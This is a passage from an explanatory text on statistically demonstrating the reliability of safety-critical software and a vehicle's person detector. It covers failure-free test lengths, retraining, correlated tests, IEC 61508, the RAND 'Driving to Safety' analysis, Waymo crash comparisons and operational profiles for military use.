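The testers have to choose a row of that table before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 encounters, see one failure and decide to continue to 4,742. If the detector doesn't fail again, they report the 95% bound for one failure. A detector with a pfd of 10⁻³ now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. If the testers are willing to extend the test up to three times, allowing one more failure each time, that probability rises to about 11%.

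Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, allowed testers to extend a test after a failure. For a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³, they required 4,602 tests without a failure, or 6,635 in total if one failed. Their calculation is Bayesian and initially assumes that every value of the pfd is equally likely. The result then depends only on the numbers of tests and failures, not on why testing stopped. Each number of tests is only one lower than the frequentist formula gives, but testers who extend the test can't also claim that their procedure is right 99% of the time. Testers should therefore decide in advance which kind of statement they intend to make.

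### Repairing the detector and continuing the count

After a failure, developers will usually want to repair the detector, perhaps by adding similar images to its training data. If they retrain it after a failure at encounter 2,000 and then run another 995 without a failure, they can't count all 2,995 encounters as tests of the retrained detector, because the first 2,000 tested a different one. The 995 since then support an upper bound on the pfd of about 0.003, three times the intended bound.

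Running the new version on the failed encounter doesn't help much, because the developers chose that encounter and may have trained on it. Retraining may also have caused new failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, not a repaired one. Strigini and Littlewood report that assessors in some safety-critical fields, such as nuclear power, begin a new evaluation after any change.

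Reliability growth models are meant to avoid restarting the testing after each repair. They predict the latest version's reliability from the intervals between failures, which lengthen as programmers remove faults. These models can work well for modest targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

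### Choosing among many models

Developers often train many versions of a detector and keep the one with the best test result. Suppose they have 20 versions, each with a true pfd of 10⁻³, and run each on 10,000 encounters. They should expect ten failures from each version. If the results are independent, however, the version with the fewest failures will average fewer than five, so its estimated pfd will average less than half the true value.

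A pass-or-fail test has the same problem. A version with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-encounter test, but if 20 such versions are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 20 run on the same encounters, they will tend to fail on the same difficult people, which reduces the effect of selection but doesn't remove it.

The simplest remedy is to choose a version using one set of encounters and test only that version on a second, unused set. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 candidates. Each version of the detector would then have to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 5,989 failure-free encounters, only twice the original number. The correction remains valid when all the versions share one test set. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* applies it to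 a choice among candidate thresholds.

The Bonferroni correction works only if the developers fix the list of candidates before they see the results. If they study the failures, adjust the training and test again on the same encounters, they gradually fit the detector to the test. Even a perfect score on those encounters may then be a poor guide to how the detector would do on new ones.

### Encounters from the same day

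The formulas so far assume that encounters are independent. Suppose the testers record 100 encounters a day for 30 days, 3,000 in all, and the detector never fails. Encounters on the same day share weather and often a route, so failures tend to cluster on particular days.

A correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how strongly failures cluster within a day. If ρ is 0.05 and the pfd is 0.001, the chance of failure in one encounter rises to about 0.051 when another encounter from that day has failed. With m encounters a day, the usual correction is

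effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. In this example it is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 3,000 encounters provide only as much evidence as about 500 independent ones. By the rule of three, they support a pfd of 0.006 rather than 0.001.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can matter, and fog could easily produce it. If one day in 50 is foggy, and the detector fails in 5% of encounters in fog and in none on other days, its pfd is 0.001 and the correlation within a day is about 0.05. A period of 30 days has a 55% chance of containing no fog, so this detector would pass the 3,000-encounter test 55% of the time instead of 5%.

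More encounters on the same 30 days would add little, because even an unlimited number per day would be equivalent to at most 30 ÷ 0.05, or 600, independent encounters. Spreading the 3,000 encounters over 300 days, ten a day, would make them equivalent to about 2,070. For a fixed number of encounters, the testers should therefore use as many different days, routes and people as they can.

The correction is only approximate for very rare failures, and it needs a value for ρ. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because there is no clustering to measure. They could instead estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or from a related measurement such as the distance at which the detector first recognised each person. Researchers have also developed more formal methods for dependent tests.

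To avoid the problem, Strigini and Littlewood recommend choosing a unit of testing long enough that successive units are independent in operation. For the supply vehicle, that could be a day, but then the 3,000 encounters would count as only 30 tests.

### The table in IEC 61508

The table of failure-free test lengths in IEC 61508 is in Part 7, Annex D. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance rather than requirements, and it covers existing software with a record of use. The standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs) have separate limits for functions that act only occasionally, on demand, and for those that act often or continuously. The table appears below as Daniels and Tudor reproduced it.

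| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free demands, 95% | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 99% | Failure-free hours, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10³ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
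| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10² | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |

The 99% confidence entry for SIL 1 in continuous operation looks like a misprint. It is listed as 4.6 × 10⁵ hours, less than the 3 × 10⁶ hours listed for 95% confidence, but higher confidence can't require less testing. The 99% entry should be 4.6 × 10⁶, which would match the rest of the column. The error may be in this copy rather than in the standard.

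All the other entries follow from the rule of three and its 99% counterpart, 4.6/p, if p is the lower, stricter limit of each band. Ladkin and Littlewood recalculated the table with the upper limit, which is enough to show that the software falls below the top of the band, and got numbers ten times smaller for each level. At 95% confidence, 3,000 failure-free encounters are enough for SIL 2 in Annex D but for SIL 3 in their table. Anyone who quotes a SIL from such a record should therefore also give the bound on the pfd.

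Assessors had told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to look up their operating hours in the table and read off a level. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a hypothetical client with records of about 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system, well above the number they calculated for SIL 3. But an operating system is not reset every hour, so each period from start-up to shutdown counts as only one trial.

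### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether testing could confirm the very low failure rates required of aircraft and other life-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement for ten-hour missions fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

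A single failure would also not distinguish this system from one ten times worse. Butler and Finelli needed three failures to limit the chance of rejecting the good system to 5% and the chance of accepting the bad one to about 1%. Reaching three failures would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same total, 3 × 10¹⁰ hours, for a failure-free test at 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether reliability growth models could shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed faults from six programs one by one. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that this program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs,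 the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Redundancy may also reduce the number of tests needed, but how much it helps depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two are wrong together. The probability of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input if failures are independent, but separate teams can make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

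Butler and Finelli showed that a feasible test could easily miss such a dependence. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Ruling out such a dependence by testing requires testing the whole system for about as long as if it had no redundancy.

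Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the 10⁻⁹ level takes only 16 days on average. They set such cases aside because they focused on real-time systems, such as flight controls that process ten inputs per second. The person detector is between these cases because it processes images continuously but may encounter a person in the vehicle's path only a few times an hour.

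### What a failure-free period predicts

In the other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect record says about the future. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an assessor begins with no preference among possible failure rates λ. For a given λ, the chance of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving t more hours as well is e^(−λ(t₀+t)). Integrating both over all values of λ and dividing the second result by the first gives

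probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For an assessor to have a 50% chance of seeing the program run 10⁹ hours without failure, it must already have run that long without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the starting assumption is artificial, and an assessor with good reasons for optimism could begin with a more favourable prior. But an assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must have put that chance at nearly 50% before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the initial figure had to be 46%.

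A similar formula applies to encounters. After 2,995 encounters without a failure, the detector has a 98.4% chance of completing a mission of 50 without one, but only about a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 without one. A commander might find such predictions easier to use than a bound on the pfd. Once failures occur, they also require more tests than the bound does. In the calculations by Strigini and Littlewood, 4,602 failure-free tests were enough both for a 99% probability that the pfd was below 10⁻³ and for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. With one failure, the first target took 6,635 tests and the second 9,229. The bound allows a 1% chance that the pfd is larger, no matter how much larger, whereas the prediction takes account of the whole range of possible values.

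Littlewood and Strigini didn't regard extreme requirements as absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they found that good development methods, formal proofs and redundancy could add only modestly to the evidence from testing. One alternative was to design the surrounding system so that it did not depend on near-perfect software. They cited Britain's nuclear industry, where guidelines never assumed a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

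Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They still thought their basic message was right and noted that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, for example, needed a probability of failure on demand no higher than 10⁻⁹. However, they objected to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone could demonstrate. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. Faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the method of recognising failures had become a larger source of doubt.

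In the detector example, too, collecting the encounters takes much longer than processing them. A computer that needs a tenth of a second to process each recorded encounter can run the 3.0 million needed for a claim of 10⁻⁶ in three and a half days. A vehicle that recorded 100 encounters every day would need about 82 years to collect that many, even if all of them were independent and correctly labelled.

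## The "driving to safety" argument and the road data since

A fleet of self-driving cars can drive millions of miles, but fatal crashes are so rare that those miles may provide little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, and concluded that test driving alone could not show this before the cars went into general use.

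Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Its record shows which parts of the argument still hold on public roads, though armed forces would find it hard to build a similar record.

### Three questions about test miles

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used these rates as their human benchmarks. To convert miles into years, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years.

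Kalra and Paddock first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The formula for failure-free tests gives 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years.

Since real cars will not have a perfect record, "Driving to Safety" also calculates how many miles it would take to estimate their death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the relative error in a rate based on x deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √x, which falls to 20% when x reaches 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving.

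Finally, they asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the number of miles is approximately

n = λ × [(1.645 + z) ÷ (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real improvement. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test with 80% power (z = 0.842) needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the same improvement, but that test has only 50% power (z = 0), so it would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting a 5% improvement with 80% power would take 215 billion miles.

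| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

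Kalra and Paddock were less pessimistic about testing for injuries and crashes than for deaths. A few million miles would be enough if there were no injuries or crashes, but they called this a theoretical minimum because Google's cars had already been in crashes. They thought comparing injury or crash rates with those of human drivers was impractical unless the cars were at least 25% better. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies to road testing, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

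The third row of the table depends heavily on the assumed 20% improvement. If the cars were 80% better than people, an exact calculation with the same confidence and power gives about 580 million miles for deaths and 8 million for injuries.

### Waymo's driverless miles

In the first large comparison by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2024) analysed 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. A second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Both papers were peer-reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the work of Kusano and colleagues.

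Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars.

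In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. The latest release on Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The table below gives event counts calculated from the published reductions. The 95% intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and treat the benchmark as known.

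| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The figure for serious injuries comes from only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Even so, chance alone does not plausibly explain the gap between three and the benchmark of 58, and it would not even if the benchmark were too high by a factor of six.

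Waymo reached these totals because two of RAND's assumptions no longer applied. It drives about 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet, and its improvement over human drivers is far greater than 20%. Kalra and Paddock's formulas still hold, but they require far fewer miles to show a large improvement in a fairly common outcome.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

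Waymo knows its own crashes and miles, but it has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had in its place. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, though they warned that it was not. People don't report all their crashes, one year's figures are only an estimate, and the rate changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

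Waymo bases its benchmarks for human crash rates on police records from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely between neighbourhoods.

Critics object that Waymo is evaluating itself. Gizmodo noted that Waymo employees had co-written much of the research the company cites. Waymo answered that the papers had passed peer review and that outsiders could download the raw data. Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew. Even The Argument's defence of Waymo's record, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, quotes an observer who would have liked outsiders to repeat some of the analyses but said that none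 had.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has since done part of that work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the automated-vehicle crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators. Many of these describe trivial contacts that a human driver would never report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

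In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. This method requires subjective judgements, but the comparison counted every "maybe" as a crash and used police figures without correcting for under-reporting of crashes by human drivers, and both choices made Waymo look worse.

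The two sets of benchmarks agree well in some cities and poorly in others. In Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Correcting for 32% under-reporting raises that rate to 1.96, almost the same as Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. In San Francisco, the same correction raises their rate from 1.27 to about 1.9, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of streets, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive.

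Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 90% below its benchmark but only about 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark, though Waymo does better than human drivers on either one.

A dispute in New York in July 2026 was over which human drivers to compare Waymo with. A report by a Hunter College research program and the advocacy group Open Plans used the city's for-hire drivers instead of all drivers. It put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times theirs, according to Gothamist. An article in City Journal responded that the report largely conceded that robotaxis were safer than typical drivers. Still, for-hire drivers are a reasonable comparison in a city where robotaxis would replace them.

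However, the ratio of 1.5 is very uncertain. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, pointed out that a single crash made up a third of the case against Waymo, which implies only three events in total. In that crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light. The impact killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. With three events, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York rate is exact.

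Leaving out that crash would lower the ratio to 1.0, but this would be fair only if the researchers also left out crashes in which for-hire drivers were blameless. A better reason to doubt the ratio is that Waymo's rate is far below that of ordinary drivers. For New York's for-hire drivers to do even better, their rate would have to be nearly 30 times lower than that of average drivers in Waymo's cities. Differences in how agencies define and record serious injuries seem a more likely explanation. The researchers have cited "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for such crashes.

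The benchmarks exclude freeways for both humans and Waymo, so they provide no evidence about freeway driving, which makes up about a quarter of human driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

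### The evidence on deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and the San Francisco crash was fatal.

The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also the wrong benchmark for a company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figures record one death against the miles of both cars. The company needs a human rate that counts the crash once for each car. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

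At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only one, the difference would be statistically significant, because a count that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. With two, the probability rises to about 6%. Waymo's published counts are consistent with one to three, so the evidence suggests a lower death rate but doesn't establish it. The calculation is also rough because it doesn't adjust for the streets Waymo's cars use.

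The IIHS study had no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's comparison would not include this death, because the crash came after the June cut-off and Dallas is not one of the five areas that Waymo compares.

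At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about a year and a half to double its total mileage, which may be enough to settle whether its death rate is far below that of human drivers. Showing that the rate is only 20% lower would still take more than 50 years at that pace. In December 2025, CleanTechnica (2025) repeated the argument that billions of miles are needed, while calling Waymo's data the main source of credible evidence so far. That argument remains sound when the goal is to show a small reduction in the death rate.

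### Evidence before release and evidence from service

Kalra and Paddock asked what test driving could show before the public used the cars. Waymo drove most of its 271 million driverless miles while carrying passengers or travelling between rides, so its results don't answer that question. In 2020, when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, it drove about 74,000 driverless miles there. At its current Phoenix benchmark of 0.10 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than 0.01 such crashes over that distance, so a clean record provided almost no evidence about serious injuries.

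The decision to launch therefore had to rest on other grounds. Waymo says that before its cars use a software release, it decides whether the release is safe enough through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. It then uses the crash data to check whether that process is working. Kalra and Paddock had similarly proposed pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use. But a pilot study exposes passengers and other road users to a risk whose size is still unknown.

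Testing before release can still identify a bad system quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They estimated that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system with that crash rate would be very unlikely to drive 2,000 miles without a crash. Showing that a good system is safe enough takes far more driving.

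Waymo also kept changing its software while the miles accumulated. An assessor who treats a retrained detector as a new item would have to treat each software release the same way. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few in each group and that researchers have long pooled data to evaluate safety technology. Pooling is suitable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. To apply the result to the current software, an assessor has to assume that the latest changes did not make it less safe.

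Suppose Waymo replaced its software every four weeks. Each version would cover about 16 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 3.4 serious crashes. If a version had no serious crashes, that would be just enough evidence to conclude, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. If it had even one, the evidence would be too weak to support that conclusion.

Waymo's school bus incidents show why the assumption about changes needs checking. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued corrective software that it said was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the deployment date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Waymo's recall filing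 reported no collisions, so the crash comparisons would not have captured this dangerous behaviour.

The service area has been changing too. The June 2026 release added Atlanta to the comparison, with 5.4 million miles and no serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A system no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board. Good results in the first five areas make good results in the next ones more likely, but the crash counts alone can't show how much more likely.

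These comparisons also cover only Waymo. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, another robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had hit. Both companies' programs later shut down. Cruise had 41 police-reportable or possibly reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published its mileage. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about how safely another developer's first driverless vehicle would drive.

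### What carries over to armed forces

Waymo's evidence came from a large fleet in daily use, with well-recorded human driving for comparison. Few military systems have either. Suppose an army owns 200 of the supply vehicles and each drives 5,000 miles a year. The fleet would cover a million miles a year, which Waymo covers in less than two days. Driving 275 million miles would take 275 years and, if each vehicle lasted 20,000 miles, wear out 13,750 vehicles. It is more realistic to test whether the injury rate is no higher than the civilian rate of 77 per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about four years without changing the software.

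The human baseline is also hard to establish. An army could compile one for supply trucks if it recorded both mishaps and miles, separated by terrain, speed and time of day. But that baseline might rest on a few million miles instead of billions, so it would be uncertain too, and comparing two uncertain rates takes more data. For a task such as telling combatants from civilians, there is no agreed human error rate. To measure one, an army would have to count how often soldiers had to decide and reliably record whether they were right.

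Even a sound comparison with human drivers would not be enough to place the vehicle in MIL-STD-882E's risk matrix, which uses the probability of a mishap. A vehicle that hit half as many people as human-driven trucks do could still have a High risk. The official who accepts that risk might find the comparison useful but would also need an absolute estimate of the mishap probability.

Waymo's cars log most of their miles on the same streets where they will drive next week. An army at peace does much of its driving on bases and training grounds, which may not represent the conditions of war. The army also can't build up evidence in wartime as Waymo did in service, by starting small and expanding as the results came in. It could open one depot route at low speed with a safety driver on board and add others later, but a weapon that a force never uses in peacetime can't be introduced gradually.

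Live firings add little evidence, because each one is expensive and uses up the weapon. If a force fires 30 missiles a year and the component that recognises targets works every time, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still about 10% after a year. Lowering the bound to 1% would take ten years of firings without a recognition failure, with no change to the component in that time.

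The argument is less restrictive for the person detector, because its testing is measured in encounters rather than miles. If the vehicle normally meets someone in its path every ten miles, a test site that stages 1,000 encounters a day provides as many demands as 10,000 miles of driving. If the detector never failed, the testers could support a pfd below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence in three days, below 10⁻⁴ in a month and below 10⁻⁵ in ten months. A bound of 10⁻⁶ would require 3.0 million encounters, which would take about eight years.

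These times assume that the encounters are independent. If failures on the same day had a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, 1,000 encounters in a day would provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent ones. Supporting the claim of 10⁻³ would then take five months, and supporting the claim of 10⁻⁶ would take more than 400 years.

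## Whether test conditions match operational conditions

A vehicle's person detector may pass thousands of staged encounters at a test site and then be used at a depot filled with wildfire smoke. The detector is unchanged, but the smoke alters how people look in its camera images. The testers' upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) still holds for encounters like those at the test site. It holds at the depot only if the test encounters were a random sample of those the vehicle will have there.

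*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states that bounds on failure probability assume each test case is as likely to be selected in testing as in operational use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list this first among the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for its test lengths.

Claims about rare failures are very sensitive to this assumption. In the earlier example with four possible demands, moving the detector to another depot raised its pfd from 0.0003 to 0.01.

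### Building an operational profile

An operational profile starts from questions about the mission. CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, lists them in a handbook on software reliability: what missions the system will carry out, where and for how long, how many units will go there, how many hours they will run, and in what environment. For the supply vehicle, the answers might be 200 vehicles on depot roads in two countries, driving day and night and meeting someone in their path every ten miles.

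The assessors must then turn those answers into probabilities of particular encounters. Suppose they describe an encounter by the light, the visibility, and the person's posture, clothing and direction of movement, with four possible values for each. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, kinds of encounter, and ten such variables would make more than a million, too many for anyone to estimate a separate probability for each.

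*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a shortcut for modelling operating conditions and applies it to automatic trains, which must detect obstacles on the track. The modeller lists attributes of the environment, such as track sections, signals, weather and road vehicles, and divides each into a few ranges. The modeller then states only how often each range occurs and describes the links between attributes with simple functions. From these, an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination of ranges. To create a test, the tester draws a combination at random and picks concrete values within its ranges.

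Correlations between attributes can matter more than how often each attribute occurs. If 10% of encounters happen at dusk and 5% in fog, treating the two as independent gives 0.5% for foggy dusk. But if half of the encounters in fog happen at dusk, the true share is 2.5%. A detector that fails mainly in foggy dusk would then have a pfd about five times the estimate that assumes independence.

The frequency of each condition also has to be estimated from data. An army could mount cameras on its existing supply trucks for a year and count how often they encounter people in each condition. If 20 of 2,000 recorded encounters were in smoke, the 95% interval for the share of encounters in smoke would still run from about 0.6% to 1.5%, and it would apply only to that year and the places where the trucks drove.

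Testers have to judge how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though he concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. He also reports experiments in which even rough statistical models gave much better results than combinatorial testing, a common method that covers combinations of conditions regardless of how often they occur.

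### Reweighting test results

Suppose the testers run 10,000 encounters, mostly by day because that is when the test site is open. The army plans to use the vehicle in a region with long nights and frequent smoke.

| Condition | Test encounters | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Share of planned use | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.19% | 50% | 0.05% |
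| Night | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.9% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Smoke | 100 | 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All | 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% | | 100% | 2.35% |

The detector failed in 0.28% of the test encounters. To estimate its probability of failure on demand (pfd) in the planned use, the testers multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use and add the results. This gives 2.35%, more than eight times the overall failure rate in testing.

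The 2.35% is uncertain, mostly because the smoke figure rests on only 100 encounters. As the true rate in smoke varies from 4.9% to 17.6%, the overall pfd varies from about 1.3% to 3.9%, even if the other two rates are known exactly. This range should probably be wider, because the smoke encounters may all have come from two or three days, and failures on the same day tend to cluster.

Dividing the same 10,000 encounters differently would have reduced this uncertainty. The standard error of the 2.35% estimate is 0.61 percentage points. It would have been 0.15 points if the testers had divided the encounters in proportion to planned use, with 5,000 by day, 3,000 at night and 2,000 in smoke. The best possible division, with about 5,700 encounters in smoke, would have lowered it to 0.11 points, so matching the planned mix achieves most of the possible reduction.

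Even a correctly weighted average can hide a group at much greater risk. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 10⁸ and the train passes, which he considers clearly unacceptable. He would require the train to meet the limit for each group separately. In the supply vehicle example, soldiers at a smoky depot face a failure rate of about 10% per encounter, whatever the average for the region.

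### Conditions with few tests or none

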